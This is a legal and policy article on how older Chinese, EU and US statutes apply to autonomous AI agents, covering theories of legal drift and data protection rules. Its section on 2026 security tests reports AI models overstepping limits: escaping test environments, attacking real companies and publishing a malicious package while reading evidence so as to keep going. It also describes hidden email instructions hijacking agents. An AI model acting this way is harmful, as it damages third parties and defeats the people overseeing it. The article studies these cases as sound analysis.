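# Can older statutes govern what autonomous AI agents come to do? Chinese, EU and US law compared

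## AI agents, emergent capabilities and the laws that apply to them

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions with tools, accounts or other software. Companies use agents to write code, book travel, deal with customers and probe networks for weaknesses. China, the European Union and the United States govern these systems mostly through laws written for other subjects, such as personal data, recommendation algorithms, published content, computer intrusion and defective products. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI in any major statute or treaty.

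A law therefore applies to an agent only when the agent does something the law already covers. The fact that makes a law apply is its trigger. For instance, handling someone's personal data triggers data protection law, and entering a computer without permission triggers the criminal law on hacking. These laws do change, as legislators layer new rules onto them, courts and agencies convert them to new uses, or their effect drifts while the text stays the same. But most of them developed at a time when a person or a firm decided on the act in question. In 2026 several AI companies reported that their systems had done things nobody had decided on.

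### The security tests of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and found three. It published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation group, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed on 9 September in a longer assessment.

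All four happened in the same sort of exercise. The tester invents a company, hides a piece of secret information on a machine in its network and asks the model to retrieve it. Irregular, an outside contractor, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. The instructions set no limits on where the models could look.

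Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as the fictional one and attacked it in four runs, reaching a database of production records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed anything.

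In July Anthropic judged the episodes "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The models believed they were in a simulation, and arguably had reason to. In September the company took much of this back, writing that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original record, editing the evidence to make the setting look more clearly real, and the model's conduct hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. The other is recklessness, in which it continues even though harm may follow. Anthropic still holds that a properly sealed network would have prevented all four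 incidents and that no model pursued a goal beyond its exercise.

Both explanations can be true, but the difference matters to a lawyer because a wrong network setting is a mistake that particular people made, while a model's disposition comes out of training. Anthropic looked for the cause of that disposition in the model's training and did not find a single root cause.

The other companies attributed their incidents to the network setup. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in a third party's service during testing, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier and that the model had not escaped from anything. Google disclosed its own case on 18 September. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with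 a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, again in an exercise run by Irregular and again with a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Google said it had contacted those affected and worked with its partner on changes to the testing. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all arose from one contractor's setup, so they are poor evidence of how often agents enter systems they shouldn't.

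In a letter to Meta that August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described these companies' models as having acted "without specific tasking direction". That is only half right, because people had given the models an aggressive task but had not specified the target.

### What separates an agent from a chatbot

A chatbot produces an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. If a user asks for a weekend in Lisbon, a chatbot lists flights. An agent given the same request may search several airlines, log in to the user's account, compare the fares with last year's trip, pay with a stored card and add the booking to a calendar. The user has approved the goal but none of the steps. The airline sees the user's own credentials and cannot easily tell that software is using them. If the agent has a memory, something it stored in March can affect what it does in June. It may also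 delegate tasks to other agents, or deal with one that acts for the airline.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which the user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the user hands over to the agent. The result can surprise the user even when the agent works as intended, because it was set up to find its own way to the goal.

Official definitions are similar. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies defined agents in May 2026 as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, uses the terms differently in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. It defines an "AI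 agent" as a system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, while "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents working over long periods with little supervision.

Osmond and Jego criticise the EU's data protection supervisor for drawing much the same line, arguing that a single system with tools already acts on the world. The 2026 incidents support this, since each of Anthropic's four cases involved one model instance working alone. Osmond and Jego also distinguish agency from ability. On their account, a smaller, older model with write access to a live database has a good deal of agency, while a very advanced model that only writes text has none. If they are right, an agent's permissions matter more to its legal risk than its ability does.

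### Two meanings of "emergent"

Training gives a language model its abilities by adjusting an enormous number of numerical settings. Developers do not write in each ability, so they test the trained model to learn what it can do. Anthropic says it tests a model before release because "we don't yet know what it is capable of".

People use "emergent" to describe both capabilities and behaviours. An emergent capability is something a system can do that its developer did not design and may discover only after training or release. An emergent behaviour is something a system does in use that nobody specified, even if everyone knew it had the abilities involved.

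The OpenAI case of July 2026 is an example of the former. The models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI had isolated that environment, so it presumably did not expect them to escape. One escape shows that the models could do this, but not how often they would succeed. With the Claude models, by contrast, the new element was whom they attacked. They used basic techniques against weak passwords and unprotected entry points, and Anthropic stresses that they exploited no complex vulnerability.

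Better numbers on agents' behaviour come from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike Irregular's exercises, this test deliberately included internet access. The testers had switched off some safeguards and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, had not told the agents what was forbidden online. The 8% rate is specific to those conditions and would not carry over to an office assistant.

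The rate also varies by model. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile that tested ten leading models as agents and found misalignment rates above 65% in eight. The task in each scenario could succeed only through a malicious act, which makes the high rates less surprising, but most of the models still chose the task.

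Emergent behaviour can still be foreseeable, because a developer may be unable to predict a particular act but able to predict the kind of act, and the law of negligence is generally concerned with the kind. Osmond and Jego argue that an agent's intermediate actions are inherently unforeseeable by the original developer, which is hard to dispute for each individual step. Nobody at Anthropic could have named the companies that Claude would attack. Yet Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness in the reports it publishes with its models, and it thinks that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. It is less clear whether Anthropic could have predicted how serious the behaviour would be, since its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

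### Four questions for a harm nobody specified

Even if nobody specified an AI agent's act, an existing rule may cover it, and it may be obvious who is responsible. This depends on which rule applies, who owes the duty, which authority can act, and what remedy follows. If any of these questions has no answer, the harm falls into a legal gap that nobody is responsible for.

In an ordinary case, a user gives a shopping agent a stored card and asks for a laptop at about €800. The agent finds video projects among the user's files, works out that a cheap machine would struggle with them, and buys a €2,400 laptop instead. No hacking or software crash is involved.

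Contract law governs the sale between buyer and shop. The UN's commission on trade law has drafted a model law on automated contracting, which national legislatures can adopt. Under it, as Reed and colleagues note, the user is responsible for the transaction unless the other side knew or ought to have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. A shop that sells €2,400 laptops every day has no reason to suspect an order for one, but it might have reason to suspect an order for forty sent to a one-bedroom flat. Payment rules in the EU and the US also protect customers against payments they did not authorise, so the question becomes whether giving an agent a card with a price in mind authorises whatever it then buys. Under China's guidelines of May 2026, agents are not to exceed the user's authorisation, and the user keeps the final decision, in the translation by Geopolitechs,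 *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. But the guidelines are a policy framework, and these principles do not settle who pays.

Who owes the duty depends on whom the user is pursuing. The EU's AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from a deployer, which uses it in its own work. A private shopper is neither. The shopper relies on the developer of the underlying model and the company that built a shopping service on top of it, and Reed and colleagues observe that no one in such a chain sees all of it. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how people will use it. The service company is often smaller and less expert, yet it adapts the model to the setting where the harm occurs. Here the service company is the natural one to pursue, because it could have built in a hard spending limit cheaply. One could also treat the agent somewhat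 like an employee, for whom an employer is responsible. But Reed and colleagues describe responsibility for both human agents and machines as less than absolute, since it depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions someone took.

A civil court could hear the user's claim, and a consumer agency could look into the matter if it received many complaints. In finance, however, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority sees a potential gap between what AI systems decide and its own ability to identify a responsible party, according to a 2026 review that Reed and colleagues quote.

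The remedy might be a refund or damages. An EU consumer has a simpler option, which is to cancel within 14 days, a right that covers most online purchases whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. Elsewhere, a lawsuit over €1,600 could easily cost more than it recovers. So all four questions have answers for the shop's claim against the user, but the user's claim against the service company may recover nothing even if there is a rule and a defendant.

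In the security tests there was not even a contract, because the companies that Claude and Gemini broke into had not bought or agreed to anything. Any answer therefore has to come from laws that apply between strangers. In at least two cases, the company did not notice the break-in.

### The main laws by trigger

The table lists the year each law was adopted. The most recent Chinese law in it, on services that offer continuous emotional interaction, took effect on 15 July 2026.

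| Trigger | China | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing personal data | Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | General Data Protection Regulation (2016) | State laws such as the California Consumer Privacy Act (2018) |
| Recommending, generating or hosting content for the public | Algorithm Recommendation Provisions (2021); Generative AI Interim Measures (2023) | Digital Services Act (2022) | No general equivalent |
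| Offering continuous emotional interaction | Measures on humanlike interaction services (2026) | No specific law | State laws such as California's on companion chatbots (2025) |
| Supplying an AI system or a large general-purpose model | No single statute | AI Act (2024) | State laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025), largest models only |
| Entering or damaging a computer system without authorisation | Criminal Law, Articles 285 and 286 (1997) | Directive on attacks against information systems (2013) | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) |
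| Harm from a defective product | Civil Code (2020) | Product Liability Directive (2024) | State product liability law, mostly court-made (from the 1960s) |
| Unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers | Consumer Rights Protection Law (1993) | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) | Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) |

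## How old rules change without being replaced: layering, drift, conversion and displacement

Several of the laws that now apply to AI agents are decades older than the agents. Even when legislators leave the text alone, a law's effect can change because courts read it differently, agencies enforce it more or less strictly, or circumstances change. Political scientists developed much of their theory of this process by studying pensions, health insurance and labour markets, but it carries over to statutes fairly easily because it deals with rules that stay on the books while their effect changes.

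### Where the theory came from

In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, the political scientist Hacker (2004) argued that American welfare programmes had come to protect people less through what he called drift. Jobs had become less secure and single-parent families more common, while the programmes stayed much as they were, so households carried more of the risk on their own. By the early 2000s most scholars had concluded that the American welfare state had survived the attempts to cut it, as its main programmes were popular and their formal rules had changed little. Hacker agreed that most programmes had survived.

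One of his examples is a clause in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which Congress passed in 1974 to regulate the benefits that employers provide. The clause, which hardly anyone noticed, exempted a health plan from state regulation if the employer financed it directly. Until then only the states had regulated private health insurance, and most plans spread medical costs across many firms. Companies rushed to finance their own plans. After that, they and their allies only had to stop Congress from amending the clause, which was fairly easy because the subject was complicated and the American system makes any new law hard to pass.

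*Beyond Continuity* (Streeck and Thelen, 2005) includes a chapter by Hacker on drift alongside studies of other kinds of gradual change. In their introduction, *Institutional change in advanced political economies*, Streeck and Thelen criticised existing work for either understating the changes under way in rich democracies or treating them all as minor adjustments. According to Capoccia's summary in *When do institutions “bite”?*, they hold that there is always a gap between a rule and how people apply it. Rule-makers cannot foresee everything and have limited control over the people who carry out their rules. The rules may also be inconsistent, outside conditions shift, and the people who are supposed to obey have their own ideas about what a rule means.

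An AI agent that chooses how to reach a goal widens this gap, because even its developer may not know which acts the rule will have to cover.

### The four modes

In 2010, Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* simplified Streeck and Thelen's list into four modes of change, distinguished by what happens to the old rules and whether anyone adds new ones.

| | Displacement | Layering | Drift | Conversion |
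|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone remove the old rules? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does someone neglect the old rules? | – | No | Yes | No |
| Do the old rules have a different effect or use? | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does someone introduce new rules? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The dashes mark questions that do not arise, because displacement leaves no old rule in force.

Displacement can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow. Mahoney and Thelen's example of slow displacement is the growth of market institutions in China and Cuba, which compete with the older state-controlled economy. As more people move to the market, it gradually replaces the old arrangements, perhaps without anyone abolishing them on a particular day.

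Layering leaves the old rules in force and adds to them. If a government gives parents vouchers for other schools, the neighbourhood schools and their local funding remain, but over time the vouchers may draw away the pupils and support they depend on. The same has happened with pensions in Europe, where Social Democrats kept conservatives from dismantling public schemes but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones. The table has a "No" for layering in the third row, which seems to conflict with these examples and with Mahoney and Thelen's definition of layering as a change in how the original rules structure behaviour. The most likely reading is that the third row covers only changes that come about without new rules. An old statute may well work differently after a legislature adds a newer one beside it.

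Drift occurs when a rule's effects change because circumstances do, while the rule and its interpretation stay the same. When Japan's population moved to the cities, its electoral districts did not keep up. Votes in shrinking districts came to count for more, which helped the governing Liberal Democratic Party stay in power and gave it good reason to leave the districts alone. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the simpler example of the American minimum wage, which does not rise with inflation and so loses value every year that prices go up and Congress does nothing.

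Conversion also leaves the text unchanged, but people deliberately put it to a new use. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission and became a general community organisation as new leaders responded to a more secular society. A statutory example is the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress passed against business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was also in restraint of trade. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen use this example to show how far the use of a law can depart from its purpose without an amendment.

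Conversion can also strengthen a law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission but, as a compromise, gave it very weak powers. The commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts read the act so broadly that the United States ended up with one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes.

Capoccia mentions a fifth mode, exhaustion, which comes from Streeck's later work and which Mahoney and Thelen leave out. In exhaustion, an institution overextends itself until it can no longer do its original job.

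### Predicting the mode from two facts

Mahoney and Thelen use two conditions to explain why one mode of change is more likely than another. The first is veto power, meaning how easily defenders of the existing rule can block a change. The second is discretion, meaning how much room people have when they interpret or enforce the rule. Officials have a good deal of discretion under a law that pays unemployment benefit to anyone "actively seeking work", because they have to decide what counts as seeking, but they have almost none when applying a pension formula.

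Strong veto power makes it hard to remove a rule or openly turn it to a new purpose, so opponents have to add something beside it or let it decay. Adding to it, which is layering, is the likely result when officials have little discretion over the old text. When they have a lot, enforcement can lapse without any change to the law, which is drift. The effect of American workplace safety rules, for example, has varied widely with how hard each administration enforced them. Weak veto power makes more direct change possible. Opponents replace a rule that leaves little discretion, which is displacement, but they can keep one that leaves a lot and use it for their own ends, which is conversion.

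Hacker drew up a similar scheme in 2004, and Mahoney and Thelen describe theirs as a modified version of his 2005 one. But when their conditions are matched as closely as possible, the two schemes disagree in every case.

| Veto power | Discretion | Mahoney and Thelen's prediction | Hacker's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Little | Layering | Drift |
| Strong | Much | Drift | Conversion |
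| Weak | Little | Displacement | Layering |
| Weak | Much | Conversion | Open revision or repeal |

The conditions differ slightly because Hacker also counts the strength of a policy's supporters when judging how easily someone could turn the policy to a new use. But most of the disagreement comes from two real differences.

Mahoney and Thelen assume that people with strong veto power can stop others from reinterpreting a rule as well as from rewriting it, so they expect little conversion when vetoes are strong. Hacker expects more conversion in that case, because reformers who cannot change the text turn to whatever it already allows. For statutes, Hacker seems closer to the truth, at least where courts and agencies are independent of the legislature. A deadlocked legislature cannot easily pass a law to overrule a judge's interpretation. It therefore helps to consider veto power over new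 legislation separately from veto power over new interpretations.

The two schemes also seem to define drift differently. Hacker has in mind a rigid rule that stays the same while circumstances change, like the minimum wage. Mahoney and Thelen's table fits a flexible rule that officials stop enforcing properly. Yet their Japanese example is of the rigid kind, because a fixed allocation of seats leaves little to interpret. For a rigid rule protected by strong vetoes, their table predicts layering rather than drift.

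Hackett's *Litigating Policy Drift* also supports the link between rigid wording and drift. It describes fixed categories and thresholds in American statutes that stay the same while society changes. Many older laws that might apply to AI agents contain such categories, including who counts as a publisher or what counts as a product. Both sets of predictions are still hypotheses for AI law.

### Classifying a statute

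The modes are more useful for describing how a law has changed than for predicting how it will. It helps to apply them to one provision over a stated period, since parts of the same law can change in different ways. The British House of Lords, for example, does not fit a single mode well. In 1958 a Conservative government added life peers to a hereditary chamber, which looks like layering. In 1999 a Labour government removed most of the hereditary peers, which is closer to displacement.

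The classification then takes four steps.

1. **Compare the text at the start and end of the period.** If the legislature removed the provision and put another in its place, this is displacement. If it kept the provision and added duties, in an amendment or a separate law, this is layering. Agency guidance is harder to place. When it creates a duty that nobody had before, it is a new layer. When it applies an existing duty to new facts, it belongs to the next step.

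2. **If the text is the same, look at how people use it.** The evidence is in court rulings, fines, official guidance and the arguments that lawyers make. If someone has turned the provision to a purpose its drafters did not have, this is conversion. Applying a law to a new tool is usually just ordinary application. A court that convicts a burglar who used a drone has not converted the law on burglary.

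3. **Find out who acted.** Conversion needs somebody to do it, such as a litigant, a judge or an agency. Drift may have a culprit too, for instance a committee that buried a bill or an industry that lobbied against one. Sometimes the culprit is a person who relies on the rule. Mahoney and Thelen describe fraudsters in Kenya who sold fake land documents, which worked only because people trusted the system of land documentation, and politicians who let them carry on. They call such people parasites and associate them with drift.

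4. **If nobody has changed the text or the reading, test for drift.** Drift requires an effect that the provision used to have, a change in the world outside it, and a different effect now that follows from that change. Without the earlier effect, the law was merely silent.

A law drifts when its wording stays the same but changed circumstances remove protection that people once had, whereas it is silent about people it never protected. A minimum wage law that has never covered self-employed people is silent about them. If companies then move a large share of their jobs into self-employment, the same law protects fewer workers than before, and it has drifted. Either kind of gap may need an amendment, and a law's age does not show which kind it has. For an AI agent, the test is whether the law protected people when a human did the same harm. If it did, and the agent's part in the act now takes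 the harm outside the wording, the law has drifted. If nobody ever had that protection, the law was silent, and blaming AI for the gap would be misleading.

Drift can also extend a law's reach. Galvin and Hacker (2019), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, count American disability insurance and welfare among the programmes that drift expanded. An old rule may therefore apply to AI agents more often than its drafters would have expected, and place a greater burden on those who have to comply.

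Political scientists disagree about whether drift has to be deliberate. In 2004 Hacker allowed that it might be wholly inadvertent, though he thought much of it was not. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen define it in 2015 as a case in which rules are "deliberately held in place" while their context shifts. Galvin and Hacker use that definition too, but treat drift as a deliberate mode of change only when policymakers consciously choose not to make a revision that would have preserved the old effect. A definition that includes inadvertent drift suits technology better, because a legislature may not have noticed that a rule has stopped working. It still helps to record whether drift is deliberate, because inadvertent drift may end once someone points it out, whereas drift that somebody wants will probably continue until the politics change.

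An old text and a bad result are not enough to show that drift is deliberate. Galvin and Hacker collect several signs of deliberate drift from earlier studies: lawmakers deliberately rejected realistic proposals for revision; the rule's effect depends on circumstances and does not adjust automatically, as a wage linked to inflation would; opponents had the means to block an update or obstruct enforcement; and the change can be measured over a reasonable period. For a statute, this means looking for failed bills, consultation responses and lobbying records as well as judgments.

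### Criticisms of the theory

Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, objected that scholars had used metaphors such as drift and layering without clear signs for telling them apart. They kept the terms, proposed observable indicators for several of the modes of change, and checked the indicators against published studies.

The ERISA clause shows how easily drift and conversion overlap. Hacker calls it a textbook example of drift, because employers' allies blocked any update while fewer and fewer people shared their medical risks. But employers also restructured their health plans to use an exemption in a law mainly about pensions, which looks a lot like conversion. Both labels can be right if they refer to different rules. The employers converted the exemption, and the states' power to regulate health insurance drifted as a result. Anyone using the terms has to say which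 provision they mean, and the theorists don't always do so.

Enforcement raises a similar difficulty. An agency may carry out fewer inspections because it is short of staff, which suggests drift, or because it has decided that the rule should mean less, which suggests conversion. The agency's actions can help distinguish the two, though the records are sometimes inconclusive. A published reinterpretation is evidence of conversion. A workforce that grows faster than the number of inspectors, which Galvin and Hacker mention in the case of the US Department of Labor, is evidence of drift.

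Hackett argues that American courts often speed up drift, so an important judgment on an old statute is not always a case of conversion. Judges tend to favour restraint and close attention to the wording, and people who lose out from drift find it hard to identify an injury that a court will recognise. When a court refuses to extend a rule to new facts, it reinforces the gap. A ruling that an old law does not cover an AI agent would therefore normally be evidence of drift, even though a judge actively made it.

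Drift is particularly hard to prove because the researcher has to explain something that did not happen. In *Reassessing Policy Drift*, Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) find the concept useful for showing how inaction weakens social programmes, but say that it "sets a high bar for empirical scholarship". The signs that Galvin and Hacker list partly address this problem, but they work best where failed bills and lobbying leave a public record. Capoccia notes that the theory has typically dealt with developed democracies. In China, where less legislative debate is public, researchers will often be able to show that a law's effect has changed but not that anyone intended the change.

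Capoccia's more fundamental criticism is that the theory makes institutions look too easy to reshape. It has categories for changes to a rule's text, and when the text stays the same, scholars applying it tend to look for drift or conversion. It offers little explanation of rules that go on working as intended. He also thinks that veto power and discretion capture only part of what drives change, and that predictions based on them depend on the unstated assumption that powerful people are pursuing a strategy.

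He would add two conditions that help a rule resist change. The first is that its categories are firmly established in people's minds, because others then disapprove of those who bend them. The second is control over timing. People who control the agenda can put off reform until the public has lost interest, by which time the coalition for change has often fallen apart. In technology policy, for example, a bad incident can produce a burst of proposed laws and then very little.

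The best reply to Capoccia's first point is to keep "no change" as a possible classification. Most applications of an old statute to a new machine probably belong in that category until someone shows otherwise. The criticism of the predictions is harder to answer. Mahoney and Thelen said that scholars had to explain change as well as classify it, but their scheme conflicts with Hacker's, which suggests that the explanation is much less settled than the vocabulary.

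Capoccia also notes that scholars often cannot agree whether a gradual change has transformed an institution or only adjusted it. Their answers depend on what they see as the institution's basic logic, and the argument can become purely semantic. The distinction hardly matters to the victim of an AI agent's act, so long as the statute covers that act.

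## Data protection law when an agent handles the data

An AI agent in an office will usually trigger data protection law before any of the other older statutes, because opening a mailbox is enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when someone processes personal data by automated means. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, and processing covers almost anything software can do with it, including reading, storing, sending and deleting. Most of the duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data, and fewer fall on a processor, who handles data on the controller's behalf. The controller must choose the purpose and the tool but not each step, so someone can still be the controller when an agent picks the steps.

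China's Personal Information Protection Law has much the same design as the GDPR, but it calls the controller a "personal information handler" and the processor an "entrusted party". Both laws exempt people who handle data for private or household purposes, but not the company that supplies the software.

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Congress has legislated by sector, so the duties often depend on who holds the data. HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors. It protects a diagnosis in a hospital's files, but generally not a copy the patient forwards to a consumer assistant. About twenty states have broader privacy laws. California's applies to businesses above a certain size, and its term "service provider" roughly corresponds to "processor" in EU law.

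### One agent, one mailbox

Suppose a firm gives its staff an AI agent that an outside vendor runs on another company's language model. An employee asks it to book a hotel for herself and a colleague. The agent searches her mailbox for the dates and finds a message in which the colleague mentions recovering from knee surgery. It books him a ground-floor room and, without being asked, tells the hotel why and stores a note about the surgery for future trips.

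When the agent reads the mailbox, the firm is the controller, and the vendor and the model company are normally processors. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, treats an agent as a means of processing like any other software. It suggests working out each party's role by asking what that role would be if people did the job. If an agent replaces the administrator who used to arrange travel and consults the same services, the firm needs no new legal basis. That reasoning is less convincing when the agent reads a whole mailbox, because a travel administrator would have received the travel dates but not the correspondence.

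Under the GDPR, the firm would probably rely on its legitimate interests, which it must first weigh against the interests of the people whose data is in the mailbox. Health data needs a further justification, and apart from the colleague's explicit consent, none fits a hotel booking well. Chinese law has no legitimate-interests basis, so the firm would need consent or another listed ground, such as a contract with the person or human resources management. If it relies on consent, it must get separate consent for health information. California requires no legal basis in advance, but a business must tell people what it collects and keep the collection reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose.

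When the agent stores its note, the main duties are purpose limitation and erasure. The firm collected the message to run its business, and a lasting record of a colleague's health is hard to describe as part of booking one trip. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* that organisations may define an agent's purposes so broadly that every possible use fits. It also expects agents to find new uses for personal information that their developers did not anticipate. Osmond and Jego object that an agent cannot widen its own purpose, and that it reads too much only because a developer failed to restrict its access. The disagreement makes little difference to the colleague, because the controller has to limit the processing on either view, but it may matter a great deal when the firm and its vendor argue over who pays.

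If the colleague asks the firm to erase the note, the firm has to find every copy. The AEPD notes that an agent's activity logs act as a second memory, and that outside services may keep their own records. It therefore wants firms to build access, correction and erasure into an agent from the start. Chinese law requires the handler to delete information once it has served its purpose, even if nobody asks. If deletion is technically difficult, the handler may only store and secure the data. California's right to delete covers information that a business collected from the person making the request, so a note based on somebody else's email might not be covered.

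When the agent makes the booking, the hotel becomes a controller in its own right, because it uses guests' details for its own business. The AEPD reaches the same conclusion about a car rental agency that supplies billing information on an employee. Telling the hotel about the surgery went beyond the name and dates it needed for the booking. In China the firm would generally also have to tell the colleague the recipient's name and obtain his separate consent before passing on his details.

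The firm can't easily avoid liability by saying that the agent acted without instructions. In April 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar excuse from Juris, a German legal database company that had sent marketing letters to a lawyer who had objected to them. Juris argued that an employee had not followed instructions. The court held that a controller can't avoid paying compensation just by blaming a person who acts under its authority, and the same reasoning probably applies to blaming software. In China the handler is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault. In California the colleague probably could not sue under the privacy act, because the act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

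Security duties apply at every step, and the mailbox makes them harder to meet because an outsider can send an email with hidden instructions that the agent may follow. The AEPD adopts a rule of thumb from computer security called the "Rule of 2". Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it takes in unchecked content, it can reach sensitive information, and it can act without approval. The AEPD's example of an unacceptable setup is an agent that answers email automatically with full access to the user's systems. The travel assistant also has all three properties, so the firm would have to make it ask before it writes to a hotel, or cut off its access to the rest of the mailbox.

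### When an action is a decision

Data protection law's special rules for automated decisions fit agents less neatly than its general duties do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and the agent's action, but the statutes make different distinctions.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Chinese law, Article 24 | California's regulations |
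|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | A decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects | Software assesses someone's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and makes a decision | Technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making on a listed subject |
| Main protection | A ban, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | Fair and transparent results; for major effects, a right to an explanation and to refuse a solely automated decision | Notice before use, a right to opt out with exceptions, and access to information about the decision |
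| Agent books a hotel room | Normally outside | Outside, unless it assesses the traveller | Outside |
| Agent rejects a job applicant | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The leading European case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it. The court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they do not object.

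After the SCHUFA judgment, an employer that lets an agent rank job applicants can't treat a manager's signature as a human decision if the manager nearly always follows the ranking. The same reasoning could apply between agents when one agent's score largely determines what another does. SCHUFA scored people for its own business, but if the vendor of a recruitment agent only scores applicants on the employer's instructions, the employer remains the controller and the decision is the employer's.

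An action can count as a decision even without a separate step of deciding. Under the GDPR's preamble, a decision may include a "measure", so an agent that closes a customer's bank account has made a decision. Booking a hotel room has no comparable effect on the traveller. The AEPD similarly places agents that collect news for employees according to their declared interests outside Article 22. An agent that sends email unprompted may still expose personal data, but the AEPD treats that as a matter of risk management and recommends making such actions reversible.

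Article 22 of the GDPR is strictest with decisions that nobody planned, because its exceptions suit decisions the controller foresaw. The controller has to show that a contract required the decision, that a law authorised it, or that the person explicitly agreed to it. Someone who consents to an agent that answers billing questions has not consented to one that closes accounts. If the agent starts closing accounts, the firm will probably have no exception to rely on.

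The firm would also have trouble explaining the decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. According to the AEPD, a poorly controlled agent may take a different path each time it receives the same input, so the firm would need a record of the run that produced the decision.

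Chinese law is narrower than the GDPR in that Article 24 covers only decisions that assess a person, so it does not apply when an agent cancels a booking because a hotel is full. It is broader in that it bans unreasonable price differences, however small their effect. If a travel site's agent charged the colleague more because he rarely compares prices, he would have a claim under Article 24, but under the GDPR he would first have to show that the higher price affected him significantly.

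California's list of significant decisions is the easiest to apply, but many harmful decisions fall outside it. It covers financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare, so an agent that shuts down someone's only email account has not made a significant decision, however much trouble that causes. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if the reviewer understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on its use.

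### Guidance, enforcement and the Chinese pacts

Regulators have mostly responded to agents with advice. The UK's ICO published a report in January 2026, though A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes that it is not formal guidance. Spain's AEPD published guidelines on 18 February, and Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, describes the AEPD as the first European authority to publish anything so detailed about agents. Both regulators hold organisations responsible for what their agents do with data. The ICO acknowledges that developers and deployers do not fully control an agent's behaviour, but says they still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

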